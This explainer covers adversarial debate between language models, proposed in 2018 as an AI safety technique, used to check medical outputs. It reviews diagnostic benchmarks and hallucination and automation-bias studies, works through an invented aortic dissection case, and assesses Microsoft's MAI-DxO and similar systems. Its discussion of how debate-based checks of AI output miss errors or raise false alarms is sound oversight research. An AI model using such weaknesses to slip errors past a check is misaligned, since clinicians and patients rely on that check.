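# Adversarial debate between language models as a check on high-stakes medical outputs

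## Why medical outputs need checking, and what debate is meant to add

Adversarial debate is a method for checking a language model's output. One model, the defender, argues that a medical conclusion is right, and another, the attacker, looks for flaws in it. A judge, either a model or a person, reads the exchange and decides whether the conclusion stands, needs revising or should go to a clinician. Often the same underlying model plays every role under different instructions. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a general AI safety technique, and several groups have since built medical systems around it.

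A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. In medicine, these models now propose diagnoses, advise on treatment, draft drug orders, write clinical notes and describe X-rays and other images. The harm from a mistake depends on the type of output. A wrong dose can reach the patient within the hour, while an invented symptom in a note misleads whoever reads the record next, perhaps months later. Drug advice can also be wrong because it is out of date. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests for this with 103 exam-style questions whose formerly correct answers refer to substances that have since been banned.

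Some errors in medical answers are hard to spot. HLTH (2026), a health-industry events company, published an informal test about a woman with a cough. She forgot to mention it at a later check-up, where her doctor diagnosed high blood pressure and prescribed enalapril. Dry cough is a familiar side effect of enalapril, but a drug cannot cause a symptom that began before the first dose. The intended answer was silent reflux, in which stomach contents irritate the throat without the usual heartburn. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures*, an account of the test on HealthManagement.org, reports that all eight models in the September 2025 round attributed the cough to enalapril, and some recommended stopping it. A patient who followed that advice would give up a drug she needed and still have the cough. Of the 13 models in a March 2026 rerun, only Gemini was consistently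 right. One vignette is not enough to rank models, but the wrong answer rests on a true fact about the drug and reads like a competent consultation, so a hurried reader has little reason to question it.

### What single models can do in 2026

The traditional benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Respan, a software vendor, lists three of the best models at about 96%. Scores this close to the maximum no longer distinguish one model from another. Exam questions also come with the relevant facts and a short list of answers, which a patient does not.

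*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians on the real records of 76 cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Each gave a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings, at triage, at the emergency physician's assessment, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they mostly said they could not tell. o1 identified the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases at triage, 72.4% at the physician's assessment and 81.6% at admission, compared with 55.3%, 61.8% and 78.9% for the better of the two physicians. The gap was widest at triage, when staff know least about the patient, and was no longer statistically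 significant by admission.

That study has several limits that matter for safety. Everyone worked from text alone. Emergency doctors often need to decide whom to admit and what to do immediately more than they need to name the disease. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1's preview version listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians. Peter Brodeur pointed out in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model may name the right disease and still suggest needless tests that expose the patient to harm. But o1 dates from 2024 and stronger models have since replaced it, so the percentages probably understate how well a model available to hospitals today would perform.

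Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reported much less favorable results the same month in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in *JAMA Network Open*. They gave 21 models information from 29 published teaching cases in stages, asking in turn for a differential diagnosis, tests, a final diagnosis and management. Every model failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis but fewer than 40% of those on final diagnosis, according to HealthDay (2026). Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

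The scoring accounts for part of that 80%. An answer earned credit only if it contained every correct option and no incorrect one, so a list with four of five conditions earned nothing. The *Science* raters, by contrast, gave high marks to a list that contained the right disease. Rao and colleagues also left the models' reasoning modes off and had no clinicians take the same test. Results were better in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a 2026 study of acute poisoning, where DeepSeek's lists of alternatives scored a near-perfect mean of 4.98, though physicians did better on the current diagnosis. Rare disease is harder for models at every stage. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026), which covered 5,213 case reports of genetic disease, the best of seven language models ranked the right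 diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser, an established specialised program.

Outside rare disease, then, models usually include the right condition in their list of possible diagnoses. They are weaker at making the list complete, particularly early in a case, and an attacker in a debate would have to supply the missing diagnosis.

### Where the remaining errors come from

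*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) defines a medical hallucination as any output that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision. The researchers tested 11 models, seven general-purpose and four specialised for medicine, on seven tasks in medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. The median general-purpose model avoided hallucination in 76.6% of its responses, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. Asking a model to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to above 97%.

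Physicians then audited the remaining errors and traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than gaps in knowledge. The enalapril answer is one such error. This is encouraging for debate, since an attacker needs no extra knowledge to point out that the cough came first. The percentage deserves some caution, though, because classifying errors takes judgement. When seven medically qualified annotators labelled model responses to 20 case records, their agreement on the type of error averaged only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

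The same project included a survey with 70 complete responses, in which 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought them capable of harming a patient. The abstract calls the respondents clinicians, but of the 75 people who took part, 23 were physicians, 29 were medical researchers, and most of the others worked in data science or engineering. A survey of this size can establish that the errors are familiar, but not how often they occur.

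*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to frequency. Its test uses 100 real cases in which physicians had written to specialists for advice, plus 1,000 variants, and specialists rated each possible action for benefit and harm. Following a model's recommendations directly carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the model never mentioned. All six models in *IatroBench* (2026) likewise scored worse for omissions than for wrong advice. Because an omission leaves nothing on the page to check, a reader can find every line of a recommendation correct and still miss the danger.

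### Why clinicians cannot check everything

The obvious safeguard, having a clinician review every output, is hard to apply because there are so many outputs. Developers officially ask for this review. OpenAI's terms for its healthcare product, quoted in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, require users to verify the information and exercise their own judgement. But 66% of American physicians already use language models, according to a figure cited by Wu and colleagues, and new models and clinical products arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them by hand. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) addresses the same shortage of physician time by proposing a jury of language models to score the harm in medical answers.

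Clinicians also tend to stop checking a tool after seeing it be right many times, which psychologists call automation bias, so a more accurate model's remaining errors can be harder to notice. A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that this group scored significantly lower. Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare innovation, gives the average scores as 73.3% with the planted errors and 84.9% without.

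Human review also fails when physicians leave out good advice. In a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians by Wu and colleagues, AI assistance improved their management plans, but they frequently omitted the model's good recommendations and performed worse than many AI systems working alone.

A warning from other models seems to help physicians who use AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians judged advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Some also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers averaged from three models of different families. That group reasoned significantly better than the group that saw the advice alone. The three models gave ratings without debating each other, so the trial isn't evidence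 for debate itself, but it supports the idea of using models to direct a clinician's attention.

### What debate borrows from medicine, and what it changes

Medicine has long used one professional's judgement to test another's. A patient facing major surgery may ask for a second opinion. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a panel arbitrates when they disagree. Hospitals bring cancer cases before a tumour board, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists discuss the patient and settle on a plan. Debate draws on all three practices and adds a role that none of them has, an attacker that must argue against the conclusion even when it is sound.

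Designers hope that an assigned opponent will catch a missed diagnosis or an impossible timeline that a reviewer inclined to agree would overlook. They also hope that a judge will find it easier to weigh two opposing arguments than to check a single answer unaided. The cough test offers a small illustration of the first hope. Grok, one of the models in the rerun, sometimes had several internal agents argue before it answered. Across 40 runs, it did better when one agent considered the timeline early enough, and it failed when none did, however much the agents criticised one another. Longer runs also succeeded far more often, so extra computation may explain some of the difference.

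Papers use the word "debate" for two procedures. In adversarial debate, the designers assign the sides and a judge decides. In cooperative debate, several models answer the question, read each other's answers and revise their own. No model is told to oppose the others, and the final answer usually comes from agreement or a vote. A tumour board is closer to the cooperative kind. Results for one procedure do not carry over to the other because they can fail in different ways. In adversarial debate, a model arguing against a right answer can persuade the judge to reject it, while cooperative models, being free to agree, may all settle on the same wrong answer.

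### Checking an answer and producing one

A hospital that wants a safeguard needs verification, which means deciding whether to trust an existing output. But much of the published evidence on debate concerns answering, which means finding the best response to a question. Researchers run debates on MedQA questions and count how many final answers are right. They often compare the result with a majority vote, which takes the most common of several answers that models have produced independently.

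Accuracy of this kind is a poor guide to how well a debate would work as a check. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a debate raises that to 840. The debate may have corrected 40 wrong answers and left the rest unchanged, or it may have corrected 120 and spoiled 80 that were right. The reported gain is four percentage points in both cases, but few pharmacists would want the second procedure used to check their drug orders.

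Sensitivity and specificity, which doctors know from diagnostic tests, describe a check better. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that it lets through. A false alarm is a correct output that the check flags, so the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity.

The share of flagged outputs that contain real errors also depends on how common errors are. If 50 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, a check with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% catches 40 of them, misses 10, and raises 95 false alarms among the 950 correct outputs. Fewer than one in three of the 135 outputs flagged for the clinician contain a real error. With a specificity of 98%, the false alarms fall to 19, and about two in three flagged outputs contain a real error. An attacker instructed to find fault with every conclusion is most likely to reduce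 specificity, which overall accuracy on MedQA does not measure.

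## How a debate over a medical answer runs, step by step

A debate starts from a model's draft answer and ends with a decision about what to do with it. Every step below uses the following invented case.

A 58-year-old man who takes tablets for high blood pressure arrives at an emergency department with severe chest pain. The pain began abruptly an hour ago and was worst at the start, and he describes it as tearing and going through to his back. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows mild changes that suggest the heart muscle is short of blood. His troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is slightly raised. A nurse has recorded a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 168 mmHg in his right arm and 130 in his left. The model's draft diagnosis is a heart attack, and its draft treatment is immediate heparin, a blood thinner.

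### The procedure

1. Give the system the draft output and the patient record.
2. Split the draft into claims that a reader could test against the record.
3. Assign one model to defend the claims and another to attack them, and settle what each may see.
4. Have the defender open with the evidence for the draft.
5. Have the attacker object, naming a rival explanation or a missing piece of evidence.
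6. Let the sides reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds, or until a round brings nothing new.
7. Have the judge keep, revise or reject each claim, or escalate it to a clinician.

### Preparing the claims and the sides

The draft explicitly claims that the man is having a heart attack and that he should have heparin now. It also assumes that no other emergency needs ruling out first. If the extraction step lists only the explicit claims, that assumption will not be debated. Omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted, so the instructions for this step should cover unstated assumptions as well as explicit claims.

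Some systems debate only part of the draft. In *Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a judge model labels each diagnosis as confident, ambiguous or incorrect, and the system debates only the ambiguous ones. This saves computation, but it makes the debate depend on the model's ability to recognise its own doubtful answers. A diagnosis of heart attack based on ECG changes and a raised troponin could easily be labelled confident and skip the debate.

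The next choice is whether one underlying model plays every role. *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) uses the simplest published arrangement, in which GPT-5.1 proposes a diagnosis, criticises it, rebuts the criticism and judges the result in four separate calls. Lv and colleagues also print a prompt that compresses this further, with a single call writing both sides of the debate and then the verdict. This saves compute, but because the model writes the objection and the verdict in one continuous text, it can make the objection just weak enough for the answer it already favours to win.

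Using different models for different roles might catch more errors, since one may have knowledge that another lacks. *Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026) tested this on questions about chest X-rays. A mixed group of three models reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 72.5% when GPT-4o played every role. But the other two models were weaker than GPT-4o on their own, so the test cannot separate the benefit of variety from the effect of using weaker models.

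Designers also decide who sees the record. In *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a system that looks for wrong terms in clinical notes, the judge receives the two experts' arguments and passages from medical reference sites, but not the note. The designers wanted it to weigh the evidence without first forming its own view of the note. However, if the attacker in the invented case misquoted the pressure in the left arm, a judge without the record would have to rely on the defender to notice.

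Summaries carry a similar risk. Lv and colleagues give their debaters a list of key findings, and their prompt for summarising the record requires normal results that help rule out a serious condition. Without that instruction, a summary would probably include a large difference between readings from the two arms but omit equal readings as unremarkable. The defender would then lose its best reply in cases where the attacker is wrong.

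### The exchange

Suppose both sides and the judge see the whole record, the sides speak in turn for two rounds, and they must cite an entry in the record or a medical source for every factual claim. Either side may concede a point.

The defender's first argument is that the ECG and the troponin both fit a heart attack. Its second is that heart attacks are common and dissections rare. According to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Diagnosis of Thoracic Aortic Dissection in the Emergency Department* (2025), acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, causes chest pain 100 to 200 times as often as aortic dissection does. Heparin is a usual treatment for acute coronary syndrome.

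The attacker's reply cites two entries in the record that the draft does not account for, the tearing pain that goes through to the back and the 38 mmHg difference in blood pressure between the arms. It proposes aortic dissection instead, in which the inner lining of the body's main artery tears and blood forces its way between the layers of the wall. If the tear reaches the artery to one arm, the pressure in that arm can fall. The College treats a difference of more than 20 mmHg as a high-risk sign. The attacker also identifies the missing evidence, an image of the aorta, and warns that heparin could turn a contained tear into fatal bleeding.

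In the second round the defender concedes that the draft overlooked the left arm, but maintains that the troponin shows heart damage, which a dissection of the aorta would not obviously explain. The attacker replies that a dissection can extend into the arteries that supply the heart and cause a heart attack. It could cite a real case from Zhou and Chen (2025), *Diagnostic dilemmas in acute type A aortic dissection with acute myocardial infarction*. A 52-year-old man had sudden chest pain and the ECG of a heart attack, and doctors treated him with a stent, two antiplatelet drugs and heparin. Two days later an ultrasound showed a dissection, which a scan traced into both coronary arteries. He died about three weeks after he first reached hospital. Zhou and Chen could not tell whether the tear came first or the stent procedure caused it, so the case does not prove that a dissection caused the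 heart attack, but it shows that ECG changes and a high troponin cannot rule out a dissection.

Speaking second let the attacker answer the defender's troponin argument directly and have the last word before the judge read the transcript. In the system built by You and colleagues, two experts draw on different reference sites and write at the same time, so neither can copy the other and the wait is shorter. But they engage with each other only in a second round, held when they disagree about the note, the wrong term or the correction. They also have no assigned sides, so the system is a partial example of adversarial debate.

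A stopping rule can let weak objections through or shut out too many. Lu and Su allow up to three turns and stop sooner if the attack is too weak, which they measure by how strongly regions of the image match the finding that would contradict the diagnosis. On chest X-rays, accuracy was 72.5% with the threshold for a serious attack at 0.3. It fell to 68.4% at 0.1, where weak objections changed good answers, and to 66.1% at 0.6, where few objections counted as serious. Another rule drops any revised diagnosis that closely resembles one the debate has already refuted. With a looser version of that rule, debates always ran to the three-turn limit instead of averaging 2.6 turns, and accuracy barely changed. The extra turns mostly repeated earlier arguments.

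Requiring sources matters most for the attacker, because a model can always suggest something that might be wrong. You et al. ran a version of their debate without the reference passages, and it flagged most of the notes. Their precision and recall figures imply that it raised false alarms on about 79% of the correct notes, compared with 26% for the full system. The full system also applies a set of rules that can overturn a finding of error, so the passages may not explain the whole difference.

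### The verdict and the test

The judge only has to decide whether the draft is safe to act on, not whether the man has a dissection, and the transcript contains enough evidence for that. It rejects the advice to start heparin, revises the diagnosis to "suspected aortic dissection, heart attack not excluded", and escalates the case to the emergency physician, recommending an immediate CT aortogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the aorta. The physician orders the scan and withholds heparin until the result is in.

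The College's guideline supports this order of events. A patient with abrupt, severe, tearing pain should go straight to the scanner without waiting for a blood test for D-dimer, which is often raised in dissection. This man also has high-risk features from two groups, the character of his pain and the difference between his arms, so the scan should cover the whole aorta.

A judge can check its decision against the aortic dissection detection risk score, which gives one point each for a high-risk condition, high-risk pain and a high-risk examination finding. This man scores 2. *Diagnostic accuracy of the aortic dissection detection risk score* (Ren, Essat and colleagues, 2024) pooled 12 studies and found that a score above 1 had a specificity of 89.3% but a sensitivity of only 43.4%. His score is therefore a good reason to scan, though a score of 1 would have done little to rule out a dissection.

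Doctors often make the same mistake as the draft. *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection* cites a meta-analysis in which 562 of 1,663 dissections, about a third, were misdiagnosed, most often as acute coronary syndrome. *Frequency of and Inappropriate Treatment of Misdiagnosis of Acute Aortic Dissection* (2007) covers 66 patients with dissection or a closely related condition at one referral hospital. Of these, 26 had first received a wrong diagnosis, and 22 of those 26 received heparin. Major bleeding occurred in 38% of patients exposed to anti-clotting drugs and 13% of the others. In the same two groups, 27% and 13% died in hospital, a difference the study describes only as a trend.

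Those figures probably overstate the drugs' effect. Misdiagnosed patients waited an average of 51 hours for the right diagnosis, against 15 for the rest, and a dissection can worsen with every hour. *Use of Anti-Thrombotic Drugs and In-Hospital Mortality in Acute Aortic Dissection Patients* (Hori, Morikawa and colleagues, 2022) studied 685 patients and found no significant difference in deaths between those who were already taking such drugs when the dissection began and those who were not. But taking a drug beforehand is different from starting heparin just after the aorta has torn. The judge can decide without settling how large the risk is, because it needs only to compare a short delay in treating a possible heart attack with giving a potentially lethal drug to a patient who has two warning signs.

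### The same patient with equal arm pressures

If the nurse had recorded 168 mmHg in the right arm and 164 in the left, and nothing else had changed, the attacker would still be right. The College recommends a scan for abrupt, tearing pain alone, and similar pressures in both arms are weak evidence against a dissection.

Normal limb pulses, a related finding, are only weak evidence against dissection. *Current Understanding of Aortic Dissection* reports a weak or absent pulse in a limb in up to 30% of patients with dissection and gives this sign a positive likelihood ratio of 5.7, meaning that it is 5.7 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If 30% of patients with dissection have the sign, then about 5% of the others do (30 divided by 5.7). Normal pulses therefore occur in 70% of patients with dissection and 95% of those without, so finding them multiplies the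 odds of dissection by 70/95, or about 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter.

For the objection to be unfounded, the pain has to change too. In this version, the man has a moderate pressure that built up over an hour and spread to his left arm, and he has no back pain. He has no inherited connective tissue disorder, no known aortic disease and no family history of it. The ECG, the troponin and the draft are the same as before.

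The attacker is instructed to object whatever it finds, so it raises dissection again. It notes that high blood pressure is a risk factor, that many dissections leave the arm pressures equal, and that nobody has imaged the aorta. Each statement is true. The defender replies that the risk score is 0, that the ECG and troponin fit a much more common condition, and that all three points would apply to many people having ordinary heart attacks. In the second round, the attacker repeats that there is no scan. The judge finds nothing new in this reply, keeps the diagnosis and the heparin, and recommends no further test for dissection.

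A less careful judge might compromise by asking for a D-dimer, but that test gives many false positives. The College puts its specificity at 56.5% at the usual cut-off, so about 44 of every 100 patients without a dissection would test positive. Many of them would then have an unnecessary scan while their treatment for a real heart attack waited. The College also warns against applying the risk score to everyone with chest pain. The score is for patients in whom a clinician already suspects a dissection, and an attacker that raised the possibility every time would put everyone in that group.

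Rules about the form of an objection only partly solve this. You and colleagues' system normally rejects a verdict of error unless at least one expert names both the wrong term and the right one. The attacker here would pass an equivalent test because it names a specific rival disease. A better rule would require it to cite a finding that is more likely under the rival explanation than under the draft. In the original case, the tearing pain and the difference between the arms meet that standard, but nothing in the second version does.

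The attacker could also be allowed to report that it has no serious objection. Published designs often let the defender concede but not the attacker. In Lu and Su's design, the defender may accept a strong counter-argument and change its diagnosis, while the attacker's only goal is to falsify the diagnosis, although it must grade its own evidence as high, medium or low. Almasoud's critic must find contradictory evidence however strong the diagnosis is. That system was 27.3% accurate on rare diseases, compared with 48.5% for a single model answering alone.

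### How many model calls a debate takes

Each turn by each side is one call to a model, and so is each judge's verdict. With s sides, r rounds, j judges and p calls for preparation, such as extracting the claims, the total is

N = p + (s × r) + j

The dissection debate took six calls: one to extract the claims, four for the two sides to argue over two rounds, and one for the judge. A panel of three judges would raise the total to eight. If the judges also decided after every round whether to continue, each would need a call per round, and the total would be 1 + r × (s + j) for r rounds, s sides and j judges.

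You et al. report four to six calls per note, which fits the formula: one call to break the note into search queries, one for each of the two experts in each of one or two rounds, and one for the judge. Each note cost about $0.04 with GPT-4o.

Debating each claim separately takes far more calls, because the sides and the judge have to start again each time. With c claims, the total is p + c × (s × r + j). The heart patients in one of Lv and colleagues' datasets had an average of 14 diagnoses each, and 14 separate debates of the size above would take 71 calls. Lv and colleagues avoid this by prompting each side to argue about all the disputed diagnoses in a single turn. This makes the turns longer, which makes it easier for the judge to overlook an important objection.

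The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of cost, because providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word) and each call has to process everything that came before. If the record has R tokens and each turn adds w, then n successive calls read nR + w × n(n − 1)/2 tokens. The dissection case has four turns and one verdict, so with a 2,000-token record and 300-token turns, the total is 13,000 tokens. Most of these come from reading the record five times, so a short, accurate summary of the record would save more than shorter arguments would.

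For a patient who may have a dissection, time matters more than either figure. When the sides take turns, the physician waits for five calls in sequence. When both sides write at once, the debate still uses five calls, but the physician waits only as long as three would take, for two rounds and a verdict. Lu and Su consider their system better suited to work such as reviewing radiology reports afterwards than to the most urgent emergency triage, where the delay could rule it out.

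## Medical systems with an assigned attacker, and what they report

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) uses one model to play a panel of five doctors, including an attacker. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese-language column, describes their roles. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and reorders it as findings arrive. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests a round, favouring those that would distinguish between these diagnoses. Dr. Challenger, the attacker, looks for findings that contradict the leading diagnosis and objects when the others settle on it too early. A fourth doctor monitors cost and can veto an expensive test that would add little, and a fifth checks that the reasoning is consistent and the test names are valid. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis, and any new result starts another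 round.

Unlike the debate over the man with chest pain, MAI-DxO has no defender or separate judge, and its attacker works on a diagnosis that is still forming. An objection can therefore lead to a test that settles the matter, which is impossible when two sides argue over a fixed record. But it also means that MAI-DxO's scores measure how well it produces answers and are weak evidence of how well it would check someone else's.

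### MAI-DxO against the plain model

Microsoft built a benchmark, SDBench, from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are hard and instructive. The person or system being evaluated sees only a short summary at first. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If a requested test isn't in the original case, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and the software estimates what the visits and tests would have cost at US prices.

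Microsoft published results using OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and results using GPT-5 in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The 2026 figures below come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 and from Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026), a Russian news report on the *Science* paper.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
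| Panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Several panels combined (ensemble) | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| **2026** | | |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Panel, no budget | 83.2% | about $5,430 |
| Panel, with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Panel, with a tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| Physicians with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
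| Physicians without references | 22.3% | – |

News coverage focused on the comparison with physicians. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, leads with the finding that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. This comparison is fairer than the 2025 one, in which Microsoft barred its 21 physicians from searching the web in case they found the published cases. But the physicians were still generalists and emergency doctors working alone, on cases that a hospital would normally pass to specialists or a team.

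GPT-5 alone accounts for about nine-tenths of that lead. It beat the physicians with references by 42.8 percentage points, and adding the panel, including Dr. Challenger, extended the lead to 47.1 points.

The panel added 4.3 points, or about 13 more correct diagnoses among 304 cases. This is a net gain, so the panel may also have turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. If it did so often, chance could explain the gain. In the 2025 tests, the panel's smaller gain over o3 was not statistically significant, nor was its gain over o4-mini, another reasoning model. All the other models Microsoft tried improved significantly with the panel, and the weaker ones improved most.

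The savings are much larger than the gains in accuracy. With the tighter budget, the panel was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone at less than a sixth of the cost. Reuters also reports that the system's work-ups cost less than the doctors' did, but this is true only of the versions with a budget. Without one, the panel spent about $700 more per case than physicians with references. The savings are weak evidence that the attacker helps, because two of the five roles exist to choose tests well and avoid wasteful ones.

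The *Science* paper adds 325 emergency cases, on which the panel was right 80.3% of the time and physicians 46.8%. In *MAI-DxO de Microsoft*, a post on a web-hosting company's blog, Blanco (2026) reports that the cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department records, and that the results held or improved when Microsoft switched to GPT-5.5. These cases are closer to ordinary hospital work than the journal's puzzles are, but comparing the panel with physicians cannot show what the panel adds to the underlying model.

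### What Dr. Challenger contributes

Microsoft's researchers read cases where the panel and the plain model disagreed. They concluded that the plain model tended to stick to its initial diagnosis, whereas the panel looked for contrary evidence and revised its own. They attributed this to both Dr. Hypothesis's running list and Dr. Challenger's objections.

One example in the *Science* paper, retold by 凤凰网, is a patient with months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 pursued a nerve disorder through a series of tests and ended with an explanation that combined several causes. The panel connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, suspected scurvy, and confirmed it by measuring vitamin C in the blood. An attacker should catch the kind of error GPT-5 made, because a nerve disorder explains weak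 legs but not bleeding gums. However, a ranked list of three diagnoses could also have kept scurvy under consideration without anyone arguing for it.

An example from 2025 points more clearly to another role, the doctor who proposes diagnoses. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. In the panel's run, Dr. Hypothesis had the decisive idea, a poison from inside the hospital, in the first round, before there was much for an attacker to challenge. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, for a total of $795.

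The accuracy figures cannot show how much the attacker contributes, because each comparison with the plain model adds or removes the whole panel. The 2025 configurations varied the budget, the permission to order tests and the number of panels, but not the presence of an attacker. The plain models were also all given the same simple prompt. Microsoft suggests that the panel may help by overriding habits that a model acquires in training. If so, a single model told to keep a list of three diagnoses and justify each test might achieve part of the gain.

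The ensemble runs several panels independently and has a further panel choose the final diagnosis. This raised accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5%, a slightly larger gain than that from plain o3 to a single panel. Repeating almost any procedure and combining the answers tends to help, so the ensemble should be compared with several runs of plain o3 combined in the same way. Microsoft regarded computation as a negligible expense, at about $0.15 a case against thousands of dollars for tests. That is sensible for a hospital's budget, but a designer still needs to know whether to use the extra calls for an attacker or for more attempts at the answer.

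A direct test would keep the other four doctors, replace Dr. Challenger with a fifth who reviews the case without instructions to oppose, and count how many wrong diagnoses each version corrects and how many correct ones it makes wrong. It would also need to include healthy patients, because every one of the journal's cases contains a disease. Microsoft acknowledged in 2025 that it could not measure false positives for this reason. Without healthy patients, the scoring would not penalize an attacker that always suspects something worse.

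The next study may help with that. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO while receiving their usual care, and to compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The first use under study is triage in the emergency department's waiting room, where many people turn out to have nothing serious. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft has given no start date.

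### The devil's advocate of 2024

Before Dr. Challenger, Ke, Yang and colleagues tested a similar role in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024). They collected 16 cases in which a cognitive bias had led doctors to the wrong diagnosis, and had GPT-4 simulate a small clinical team. One member made the final diagnosis, and another acted as devil's advocate against anchoring (clinging to a first impression) and confirmation bias (noticing only what supports it). The team also included a specialist and a facilitator who kept the discussion from closing too soon.

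The model's initial diagnoses were all wrong. After discussion, the best arrangement of roles had the right diagnosis among its top two in 61 of 80 runs, with five runs for each case. Much of that improvement came from the starting point, because discussion could only help when there was no correct diagnosis to overturn. Allowing two final diagnoses also made success easier. The 2024 study showed that a model can recover from a misleading start when other roles question it, but it could not show how often a devil's advocate does harm.

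### Dialectic-Med and the search for contrary evidence

In Lu and Su's Dialectic-Med, the defender proposes a diagnosis from a medical image, and the attacker searches the image for regions that match a contradictory finding. If the defender reports fluid around the lung, for instance, the attacker would look for the sharp lower lung border that fluid normally blurs. The search is supposed to give the defender a new reason to change its answer, which simply asking "are you sure?" does not.

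The system counts an attack only if it passes a threshold. Raising that threshold until few attacks counted lowered accuracy on chest X-rays by 6.4 points, with the underlying model and the roles unchanged. This is close to testing the system with the attacks removed, and it is better evidence that the attacks improve accuracy than any comparison between a full system and a plain model.

Two other explanations are possible. A stricter threshold also ends debates sooner, so the loss might come from the missing turns. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since extra turns made little difference elsewhere in the study. The second is harder to rule out. An attacker that searches the image is also looking at it a second time, and a neutral reviewer sent back to the same regions might have found the same errors. Letting weak objections count gave back about two-thirds of the gain.

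### Systems that check clinical notes

Two systems use debate to find errors in existing clinical notes, which is much closer to the safeguard a hospital needs. Both create opposition mainly by giving the debaters different reference material.

*Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate* (Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz, 2025) describes a system in which two models debate whether a medical note contains an error. One model consults material from the Mayo Clinic and the other from WebMD, a consumer health site. A judge decides based on the quality of their medical reasoning. It also receives feedback on each debater's past performance, so that it can learn which debater to rely on in which situation. The system reached 78.8% accuracy, better than single models and earlier systems with several models.

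That comparison changes at least three things at once, because the full system adds the debate, the two reference sources and the feedback on past performance. A single model with access to both sources would be a stronger baseline than one without them. An accuracy figure also does not show the false-alarm rate.

BLUEmed, the system by You and colleagues, divides its sources in a similar way. When it was tested without the reference passages, false alarms roughly tripled even though the debate continued, so debate alone did not stop the system from flagging correct notes.

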